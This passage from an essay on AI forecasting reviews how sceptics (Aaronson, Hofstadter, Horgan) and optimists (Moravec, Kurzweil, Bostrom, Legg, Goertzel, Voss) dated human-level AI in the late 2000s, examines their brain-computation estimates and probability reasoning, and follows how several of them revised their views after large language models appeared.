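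Only the first and last of these reasons bear on the date, and they conflict. If even the best climbers cannot judge the distance to the top, Aaronson could not judge it either. Michael Vassar, who thought the singularity much closer, commented on the post that he could think of only a few human goals that had taken centuries of work to reach and essentially none that had taken millennia. In response, Aaronson restored a phrase he had cut from his first draft, about the "obvious potential for black swans along the way". He explained that he expected AI to take centuries or millennia if no surprise changed the terms of the question, an assumption he called far from safe. People usually quote the forecast without this condition, which makes it much stronger.

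Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, told Aaronson that he was confusing ignorance of "AI's key" with knowledge that AI was far away. Aaronson replied that he did not think there was a key. Like cancer or climate change, AI was a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors with more keys behind them. This is his best argument for a long wait, because it would explain why fifty years of separate successes, such as programs for chess and checkers, had added up to so little breadth.

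William Newman, another commenter, reasonably replied that relatively few genes control the layout of a baby's brain, so the design of a system that learns as well as a baby might be no more complicated than an operating system. The million keys would then describe what an adult knows, which the machine could learn, and programmers would have to supply only the learner. However, a small design can still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can take longer to guess than an operating system takes to write.

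### Hanson's way round the problem

The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog with *Aaronson on Singularity* (Hanson, 2008). He agreed with nearly all of Aaronson's points, including that "hand coded AI seems damn hard and far off", that most economists expected steady modest growth, and that AI need not end poverty or despotism. But he thought machines would probably reach the human level within about half a century by another route, whole brain emulation.

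In an emulation, researchers scan a particular brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell behaves, and run the whole model on a computer. If the scan and the models are good enough, the result thinks as that person did. This requires no theory of intelligence, just as a person can photocopy a page without being able to read it. Emulation therefore avoids Aaronson's most important reason, because researchers would not first have to answer the open questions about thinking. Fisher and Severini's diagnosis also does not fit this dispute, because Hanson largely shared Aaronson's view of economic history and disagreed with him about this technology.

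But emulation also requires a scanner that records enough detail and an understanding of which details matter. In a comment on his own post, Aaronson cited an argument by Richard Jones that tiny machines would have to work in the hot, wet environment of the body, so engineers would end up reinventing molecular biology and trying to catch up with three billion years of evolution. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's plan to send such machines through a living brain, but a weaker one to scanning a preserved brain outside the body.

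Hanson did not explain in the reply how he arrived at half a century, so it is hard to call his date better supported than Aaronson's. Hanson's date, about 2058, may still prove right. But his reply mentioned only two routes to human-level AI, writing it by hand and copying a brain, and the AI of the 2020s came from a third, training networks on data. Aaronson had studied machine learning and Hanson knew that it existed, yet neither considered in this exchange that it might produce human-level AI by itself.

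Hanson was more convincing about how to respond to ignorance. He said that study could reduce it, and that few good academics studied the subject because most thought it silly. Even a modest chance of such a large change deserves some attention, and he thought this one deserved more attention than China's military power or global warming. Aaronson's post gives a reason for one scientist to work on something else, but not for nearly everyone to do so.

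### Hofstadter and the depth of the mind

In September 2007 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist known for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told interviewers he was very glad that AI still had "a very very long ways to go" (*An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008). Asked whether the slow progress of AI had disappointed him, he replied, "Not at all". He would have been extremely upset if researchers had come close to human intelligence, because it would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep". He supposed that this would happen eventually, but he did not want to be there when it did.

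This is an argument, though it sounds like a preference. The reasoning is that a few decades of research could produce a human-level machine only if the human mind were fairly shallow, and the mind of an Einstein or a Chopin is not, so a few decades will not be enough. The claim that such minds are not shallow is the weak step, because it rests on an impression. People cannot see how complex the mental process behind a mazurka is, and something can seem deep because nobody understands it.

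Hofstadter also had some evidence from the computer models of mental processes that he and his doctoral students built. He got "a huge kick" out of how inflexible they were, and he could not believe that anyone would capture human depth in the "horribly rigid computational devices of our era". The programs were a fair sample of what programmers could achieve by designing mental processes themselves, but they were little evidence of what a very large network might learn from examples.

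Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder also asked about Kurzweil, and Hofstadter said that Kurzweil's desperate hope of escaping death clouded his scientific objectivity. Hofstadter's own objectivity could be questioned on similar grounds, since he had just explained how badly he wanted AI to be far away. He estimated "centuries, at least" for Kurzweil's whole vision of uploaded souls living in virtual worlds, a more distant goal than a machine that can do an adult's work. He immediately added that he didn't know and was not a futurologist.

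### The brain specialists

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, published a special issue on the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette explained that the magazine had invited half a dozen people with relevant expertise, most of whom were not on record as embracing or rejecting the idea. This was a sensible way to avoid the selection bias of conference surveys, but his references to "singularity dogma" and the idea's "loopy glory" do not sound neutral.

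In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked the reasoning itself, which he described as taking exponential growth and working it through to its logical conclusion. He thought the result was so bold that people set aside their disbelief. The magazine's summary of his article called the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Like Aaronson's complaint about the curves, Nordmann's argument removes a reason to expect AI soon but doesn't show that it will come late.

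In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the science writer John Horgan argued that the brain is far too complex for anyone to replicate in a computer "anytime soon". He reported that brain specialists found enthusiasts for the idea naive. The abstract gives the example of the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who said that each brain is unique and constantly changes in response to experience. If so, what researchers learn from one brain may not apply to another, and a brain scan goes out of date.

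This is a serious problem for Hanson's emulations and for Kurzweil's hope of immortality, but it is a problem for human-level AI in general only if achieving it requires copying a brain. A machine can do an accountant's work without reproducing the accountant's unique brain.

In the same issue, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) thought that people would "eventually" create artificial consciousness, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios described. They reasoned that consciousness is part of the natural world. This places them with those who expected a long wait rather than those who thought it impossible. But their forecast was about consciousness, so, like the "never" votes at AI@50, it may be weak evidence of when machines will do an adult's work.

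### What the sceptics said later

Horgan's view had changed little when he updated his article eight years later, at the age of 62. He again said that uploading would have to wait until scientists cracked the neural code, the rules by which brain cells produce thoughts. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* calls this science's hardest problem. In IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, a summary of his argument, he concludes that the singularity is a religious vision, not a scientific one. AI's later success does not refute his claim about uploading, because engineers succeeded without cracking the neural code. For the same reason, his argument did not prepare anyone for their success.

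The disagreement continued through the first years of deep learning. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked Hanson, Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others when human-level AI would arrive, and it headed their answers *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*.

Aaronson changed his view considerably after the arrival of large language models, networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Should GPT exist?*, he wondered how anyone could stop being fascinated by the OpenAI models long enough to be angry about them. In December 2023, critics reminded him of a 2009 podcast in which he had told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI could plausibly take thousands of years and that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". He answered in *On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson, 2023) that he had been wrong not to take more seriously the chance of a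 civilisation-altering change within a decade or so.

Aaronson's phrase about the exponent means that he did not know whether the wait was nearer to ten years, a hundred or a thousand. If someone spreads belief evenly over the exponents from 1 to 4, that is, from 10 years to 10,000, a third of the probability falls within the first century and about a tenth within the first twenty years. A person who held that view in 2009 should have thought a breakthrough by 2029 unlikely but well worth preparing for. Aaronson's mistake was to behave as if the chance were negligible. His own diagnosis is similar. He wrote that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change, and not on those who predicted that things would stay the same. He concluded that nobody should use "radical ignorance" as an excuse for assuming that everything will stay basically the same.

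Aaronson no longer inferred "not for a very long time" from "nobody knows how". He still doubted trends, and said that even with hindsight he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key, whereas progress came from making neural networks much larger. That is a fair point against Yudkowsky, but it also counts against the idea of a million little keys, since one general method solved a great many of the problems.

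Later progress also weakened his most important reason from 2008, though he did not say so. He had thought researchers would probably have to answer easier questions about intelligence first. In 2023 he wrote that people still could not predict which abilities would appear at which model size, because they did not understand well enough why deep learning works. If so, engineers produced these abilities without answering the easier questions, which are still open.

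Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, made a similar admission in a comment on Aaronson's post. Around 2010, he wrote, researchers thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory suggested that such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". New methods might have taken a hundred years or a thousand to find. He now thought they had vastly overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Unlike most sceptics, Belkin had a technical reason for expecting a long wait, but it was wrong.

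Norvig, the Google researcher who had spoken at AI@50, drew the opposite conclusion about Kurzweil in the same comments. He thought some of Kurzweil's predictions rested on little more than the assumption that everything follows an exponential curve. But many had come true, and Kurzweil's predictions had done better than his own, so over time he came to lean towards Kurzweil's view.

In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), Hofstadter said he had expected anything even remotely like a human mind to be hundreds of years away. Then machines began to do things he had thought they couldn't, such as beating the best players at chess and Go, translating between languages, answering difficult questions and writing poetry. He described it as traumatic "when your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". Part of him now thought that machines would eclipse humans in five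 years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

He knew that the systems still made absurd mistakes. He had seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form $3n + 1$ is odd, which fails at $n = 1$. But so much of the output was coherent that he felt he had to accept that the symbols had some meaning, and that the systems therefore had ideas, could think and were conscious to some degree. He had once argued that AI was remote because the human mind was so deep. Now that AI seemed close, he thought the mind was perhaps "not so mysterious" as he had imagined.

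Hofstadter told Kim that he was surprised partly because he would never have expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. That describes a single pass through the network. But a language model produces text one piece at a time and reads each piece back in before choosing the next, which lets its output influence its later steps. Such loops are close to what Hofstadter had always thought a mind needed, so he may have given up more of his theory than the evidence required.

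The change was also less sudden than it looked. The essayist Gwern notes in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* that Hofstadter had energetically criticised the earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, while expressing fears like these in private since at least 2014. In Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Hofstadter traced his doubts back further. Around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's mechanical successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it to 2033. If he remembered the order correctly, he had moved the date four centuries earlier well before 2007, when he told interviewers that Kurzweil's future was centuries away.

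## The view that human-level AI was ten to forty years away

People who expected human-level AI within ten to forty years had no theory of intelligence either. Most of them started from the computing power of the human brain, which they thought they could estimate, worked out when an affordable machine would match it, and added some years for the software. A smaller group thought that computers were already fast enough and that a small team with the right design could build human-level AI in about a decade.

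Such dates were common among enthusiasts. In September 2007, about 600 people attended a Singularity Institute conference in San Francisco. Bailey (2007) opened his report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, by asking what a super-smart machine would do with humans "by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest".

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs did a similar job, so he could compare the two directly.

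Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer that matches the retina must execute

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

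instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec therefore multiplied by $10^5$ and got $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so $10^{14}$ instructions per second allows 1,000 for each. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Programmers can write such a program for the retina because people know what it computes. Nobody knew this for most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which does most of what people call thinking. The estimate therefore assumed that the software problem had been solved, and a machine built without that knowledge might need far more power.

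In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. This fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. But Moravec had no separate way to measure that fraction. The check is weak support for his estimate, because a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible and would have implied a brain ten times as powerful.

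Moravec (2004) described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his estimate had also changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got $10^{12}$. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got $10^{13}$. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got $10^{14}$.

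Moravec's dates changed too, mostly because of money. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but no such project happened. At the end of the 1970s he thought that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely to him, so he began to wait for computers to get cheaper. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to match the brain by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold and cut the price to $1,000, but still arrived at about 2030 because computing costs had started to fall faster.

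### Kurzweil's higher figure

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil compared Moravec's result with two others. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written software that located sounds as well as people do, using about $10^{11}$ calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which suggests about $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, at about $10^4$ calculations per second for each neuron. For $10^{11}$ neurons, that gives $10^{15}$. Kurzweil adopted $10^{16}$, which he considered conservative.

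The agreement between the three results is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share an assumption. Each is extrapolated from a part of the brain that handles sensation or movement, since researchers understood those parts best, on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom of Oxford University gave a reason to accept this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He argued that evolution had probably optimised a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. If so, the cortex should have more redundancy than the retina, and an efficient program could save at least as much computing in replacing the cortex as in replacing the retina.

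Bostrom also calculated the computing power needed to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. He multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about $10^{17}$ operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower. Estimates for more detailed simulation were higher. Kurzweil thought copying a particular person's mind would take about $10^{19}$ operations per second, and Bostrom noted in 2005 that Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, would need about $2 \times 10^{19}$ for a whole brain.

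The estimates therefore differed by a factor of 100,000, mainly because nobody knew how much of the brain's detail a program would have to reproduce.

### From computing power to a date

The next step was to extrapolate the price of computing. Suppose that the power a fixed sum buys doubles every $d$ years. A buyer who can get $C$ operations per second today will be able to get $B$, the brain's requirement, after

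$$t = d \log_2 \frac{B}{C}$$

years. Kurzweil put the personal computers of 2005 at a little over $10^9$ calculations per second. The formula then gives these dates for a personal computer as powerful as a brain:

| Estimate for the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ (Moravec) | 2022 | 2030 | 2038 |
| $10^{16}$ (Kurzweil) | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |
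| $10^{19}$ (Kurzweil, for copying a person) | 2038 | 2055 | 2071 |

A hundredfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds 6.6 doublings, which take about seven years if computer power doubles annually, ten if it doubles every 18 months and thirteen if it doubles every two years. The method appealed mainly because even a hundredfold error about the brain would shift the hardware date by only about a decade.

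The rate of progress matters just as much. Moravec's date of 2030 corresponds to computing power doubling every 18 months. Kurzweil thought a brain needed a hundred times as much computing as Moravec did, yet he expected a $1,000 machine to provide it by about 2020, ten years earlier. Computing power would have had to double every eight months from its 2005 level to meet that date.

Kurzweil had two reasons for such a fast rate. First, he thought the growth of computing was itself speeding up, and when he extended his chart of past prices on that assumption, it reached $10^{16}$ in 2025. Second, he brought the date forward five years, to 2020, by allowing for shortcuts such as chips designed for one repetitive job and the spare capacity of other people's computers on the internet. Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), his statement to Forbes, attributes the 2020 date to the semiconductor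 industry's projections alone.

His confidence that errors hardly mattered also depended on accelerating growth. He wrote that if his brain estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would be delayed by only about eight years, and if it were a billion times too low, by about 21. With a steady doubling every 18 months, the delays would be 15 and 45 years.

The date also depends on which computer is meant. Bostrom asked when the world's fastest supercomputer would match the brain. Starting from the speed record of December 1997, he got 2004 to 2008 using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and 2015 to 2024 using his own upper bound. He added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for such machines. Moravec thought nobody would devote a $20 million computer to making one imitation human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available",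 so he expected researchers to wait until the machines were cheap.

### The extra years for software

Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he put the hardware at 2020 and the software at around 2030. His 2008 Scientific American article, *Merging of Mind and Machine*, gives almost the same dates, 2020 and 2029. He had also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

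His better-known date of 2045 concerns something else. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy $10^{17}$ calculations per second, and the world would spend $10^{12}$ dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so every year would add

$$10^9 \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}$$

calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil did not consider this enough for a singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, $1,000 would buy $10^{26}$, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. So the 2045 date refers to a transformation of civilisation, which he expected about sixteen years after human-level AI.

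At AI@50, Kurzweil claimed that people could be confident of a machine that could pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many participants disagreed. He gave a talk with a similar title on 15 July, which Chao and Aggarwal (2006) recorded in notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. He said that the power of information technology and the resolution of brain models both doubled every year. He compared technological progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the movement of a single molecule is not. He also argued that the brain's design must be manageable, since the human genome compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes.

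Newman made a similar argument about genes to Aaronson two years later, and it has the same weakness, that a short design can take a very long time to find. Kurzweil answered that researchers wouldn't have to search blindly, because scanners would show them how the brain does it. He told Forbes that scientists already had models of a few dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which has more than half the brain's neurons. He concluded that they would have effective models of most of the brain within two decades.

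The cerebellum is a poor measure of progress, though. Kurzweil himself wrote that it repeats one wiring pattern billions of times, so a model of it covers half the brain's neurons but much less than half of the design. Even with sharper scans that show which cells connect to which, people still have to work out what the connections compute.

Ray Solomonoff, who had gone to the 1956 project to convince everyone of the importance of machine learning, was also optimistic at AI@50. He predicted that really smart machines were not far off and thought the danger was political, because the technology would give individuals and governments a great deal of power. He was vague about the date, but his forecast contrasts sharply with Selfridge's and More's answers to the same question.

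Moravec was more cautious than Kurzweil about both hardware and software. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected them to cost $1,000. He allowed twice as long for the software as Kurzweil did, which accounts for much of the gap between Kurzweil's date of 2029 and his own of 2050.

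In 1997 Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that within about fifteen years people would know enough about the brain's principles to imitate them on a computer. He used this guess to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, defining superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. In March 2008 he clarified that he had meant only to present the case in favour, and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by that date. He must have thought human-level AI by 2033 somewhat more likely, because it is the easier goal, but he gave no figure for it.

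### Whether speed supplies the algorithms

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer is useless without the right program. Moravec had heard it since the 1970s from his adviser, McCarthy, who argued in many essays that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, the falling price of computing is almost no help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and the ten or twenty years added for software are a guess.

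Developments in hardware soon supported him. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, more than twice Moravec's figure for the brain. Bostrom noted this in a postscript and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. There had still been none by 2008. The lack of a breakthrough does not refute Moravec, who had thought since the mid-1980s that anyone was unlikely to devote a supercomputer to AI. But even someone who owned such a machine in 2005 would not have known what AI program to run on it.

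Moravec and Bostrom replied that AI had failed earlier because computers were too slow. Moravec explained that from the 1960s to the 1980s, AI researchers worked with about a million instructions per second, which on his scale is the brainpower of an insect. Computers got cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, so the available computing power stayed at that level. When it rose in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances and programs began to read text and recognise speech. On this view, the decades of slow progress were no reason to expect that progress would stay slow.

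This is a good answer to anyone who inferred from fifty years of disappointment that human-level AI was centuries away, but it does not show that progress keeps pace with hardware. For example, computers improved only a little between DARPA's desert races of 2004 and 2005, and the vehicles got much farther in 2005 mainly because of better software.

Moravec's most far-sighted reply received less attention. He noticed that as robot programs grew from a few hundred thousand bytes to tens of millions, programmers stopped writing most of the content by hand and let the programs learn it from examples. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large training sets. The manufacturer would then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. If a program can learn most of what it needs, more computing power does supply part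 of the missing software. Somebody still has to find a good method of learning, but that is a much smaller task than writing down everything an adult knows.

Bostrom also expected machines to learn, but he doubted backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts each connection that contributed to it. He thought it worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. Engineers later used it to train far larger networks. So a forecaster in 1998 could be right that the software was missing but not realise that an important part of it already existed and mostly needed a fast enough computer.

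### Legg's probability distribution

Shane Legg largely accepted the objection about algorithms but still expected human-level AI in the 2020s. He had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and was spending time among neuroscientists in London. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

In his annual review of predictions in December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that he had for ten years predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened. By his own recollection, the 2025 forecast would date from about 1999. This time he tried to put his beliefs into numbers. The most probable year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

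The peak of a distribution (the mode) and its average (the mean) differ whenever one side stretches farther than the other. Suppose someone gives a three-quarters chance to 2025 and a quarter to 2037. The most probable year is 2025, but the average is

$$0.75 \times 2025 + 0.25 \times 2037 = 2028.$$

Legg said he had not become more pessimistic. The probability he assigned to the years from 2030 to 2040 made his average estimate later, because even a small chance of a long delay raises the average. He thought human-level AI could not arrive much before 2018, since nobody was close to it, but could easily take an extra decade.

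At the end of 2011 Legg described the curve as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that bell curve, then

$$\frac{\text{mean wait}}{\text{most probable wait}} = e^{3\sigma^2/2}.$$

Counting from the start of 2010, the most probable wait was 15 years and the mean was 18. The ratio of the mean to the most probable wait is 1.2, so $\sigma$ is about 0.35. The shortest period that contains 90 per cent of the probability then runs from about 2018 to 2038, which is close to what he published. His numbers were therefore consistent with one another, but this does not show that they were right, because the calculation starts from his own beliefs.

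Legg's first reason was hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle. He had long been sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that growth was accelerating. After collecting data, he saw some evidence of acceleration but doubted that it would last.

He also reported that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could multiply matrices at about $10^{13}$ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the whole human brain. Moravec, quoted by J. Storrs Hall in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, had compared the personal computers of 2008 with a guppy's brain, which weighs a tenth of a gram and on his scale is equivalent to less than $10^{10}$ instructions per second. The graphics cards account for the thousandfold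 difference because they do many simple calculations at once. Neural networks consist mostly of such calculations, and Legg had read that less powerful cards trained some of them about a hundred times as fast as an ordinary processor.

He wrote that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He argued that hardware still mattered because faster computers let researchers test more ideas, and they make less efficient algorithms usable. This is the best of the optimists' replies because it doesn't depend on speed replacing ideas.

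Legg's other evidence came from neuroscience. The brain seemed to him "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". One part of it seemed to use reinforcement learning, in which an animal or program learns from rewards which actions to repeat. Leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how this worked. The cortex was much harder to understand. He wrote that more detailed wiring diagrams would not be very enlightening by themselves, and that for at least five years neuroscientists studying the cortex would probably be of little use to AGI. Here he disagreed with Kurzweil, who expected the software to come largely from better brain scans.

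He looked to machine learning for that part instead. He guessed that within ten years researchers would develop networks that could build layers of increasingly abstract patterns from data, and that these would do the cortex's job in an AGI. He listed several candidates, including deep belief networks, an early type of deep learning. His date therefore depended on a plan with two main parts. He thought people nearly understood one, and he expected the other by about 2019. Few forecasters of the time identified the missing pieces so clearly.

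The blogger Al Fin, in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, replied within days that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so machines would need new paradigms as well as speed. He thought that developing them without a working example to copy would take longer than the optimists expected. He is right that the brain does not execute a list of instructions as a computer does, but computers can simulate processes that don't work that way, such as thunderstorms, well enough to forecast them. He also admitted that machines might find an algorithmic path of their own, so his argument supports a later date more than a different goal.

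### A small team within a decade

Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss each ran a small company that was trying to build AGI. Both thought that the necessary ideas already existed and that they did not have to wait for cheaper computers or better brain scans.

Voss (2006) made the bolder of the two forecasts, writing in early 2006 that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented" and that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. His own company, Adaptive A.I., projected three to six years, which meant 2009 to 2012. It aimed to develop what he called a highly adaptive, general-purpose AI engine. That phrase describes what he hoped the engine would do, but not how it would learn to reason across many kinds of task, which was the part nobody else knew how to build.

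Goertzel, who later helped run the survey at AGI-09, described how his company, Novamente, combined several methods in one system, each suited to a different kind of memory, such as facts, skills, past events and sensations. The methods would share one store of knowledge, a network of nodes and links, and would help one another, which he called "cognitive synergy". The system controlled a figure in a simulated world, where a human teacher used a second figure to try to teach it.

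In Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel also said that many AI researchers, including Minsky, expected to reach AGI by solving many small problems and combining the solutions. He did not think this could work, because he considered narrow AI and AGI to be very different kinds of problem. The achievements of 2004–2008 give him some support, since a decade of better chess, driving and translation programs had produced no system that could do all three. But his own design also combined separate methods, and its success depended on whether they would help one another, which only a working system could show.

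In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had seven years left, but added that the original forecast was ten years if people really tried. According to a sceptical live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he spent much of the 2009 talk on the ambiguity of ordinary language, a problem as old as AI. He also cited programs that had found useful results in scientific data, which the reporter dismissed as old news. He finished by asking for money and programmers.

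Unlike Voss, Goertzel made his ten-year estimate conditional on funding. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted AI predictions into types, distinguish a dated forecast from a plan, which claims that a particular project will succeed if someone carries it out. Goertzel's estimate was part of a plan. Nobody gave him the money, so the absence of AGI in 2016 does not prove him wrong. But he had no reason to expect the funding, so his estimate was never a good prediction of when AGI would arrive.

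Even sympathetic listeners mostly thought AGI was more than ten years away. At the same summit, the engineer Itamar Arel asked who expected AGI within a decade, and The New Atlantis estimated that about a fifth of the audience raised their hands. Arel was surprised that so few did.

Commercial pressure also pushed both companies toward narrow work. Goertzel said that his clients, who included the US National Institutes of Health and Army intelligence, wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns and analysing language. None of them would fund the long and difficult work of building a system that understood itself. Voss's company took five years to get off the ground, according to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, and then sold software that answered companies' telephones. Voss said of people who hate talking to such machines, "we'll have you hate it less". The product was useful,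 but it was the kind of narrow AI he had set out to surpass.

### What the optimists said later

Voss and Goertzel both continued to pursue human-level AI. IEET's introduction to a later interview with Voss listed his "[revised] optimism and timeline" among the topics. Goertzel argued in a recorded debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (Shapira), for developing AGI faster and spreading control of it widely.

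Bostrom was still cautious in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought it reasonable to give human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. This is closer to his 2008 clarification than to the optimistic case he had outlined in 1997.

Legg repeated his forecast so often that people began to cite it for its consistency. His central date stayed at 2028, but his range of likely dates came to extend much later. In 2009 he put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036, which left at most 10 per cent for everything after 2036. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, which left 10 per cent for everything after 2050.

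Legg later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50–50 chance by 2028, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that there was a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He defined this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that.

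Legg also proposed a test for human-level AI. The system would first have to pass a large set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system would then search for weaknesses for months, and would have to find none. This is far stricter than an hour of conversation with a judge, so a machine could pass Kurzweil's test years before it passed Legg's.

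According to Frontier Voices' profile *Shane Legg*, he has given the same 50–50 forecast of minimal AGI since 2009. That is slightly wrong, because in 2009 he gave an average date of 2028 for "roughly human level" AGI, and his curve reached even odds at about 2027. Minimal AGI means a machine that can do what most people can do, which is close to "roughly human level".

Legg's date had not moved by 2025, but he had in effect become more optimistic about the years that remained. On the log-normal curve of 2009, a person who reached the end of 2025 without seeing AGI should have given it only about a one in three chance of arriving by the end of 2028, whereas Legg gave it one in two.

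## The view that the date was unknowable, and the chance of a sudden breakthrough

John McCarthy thought it was a mistake to name a year for human-level AI, as Kurzweil and others had done. He expected people to build it, but he believed they still lacked some fundamental ideas, and nobody can predict when someone will have an idea. He estimated that it might take five years or 500.

McCarthy had given this range for decades. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, traced it to a 1977 article. In that article, McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, but "you want the Einsteins first". In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots, and McCarthy (2004) repeated it in a lecture.

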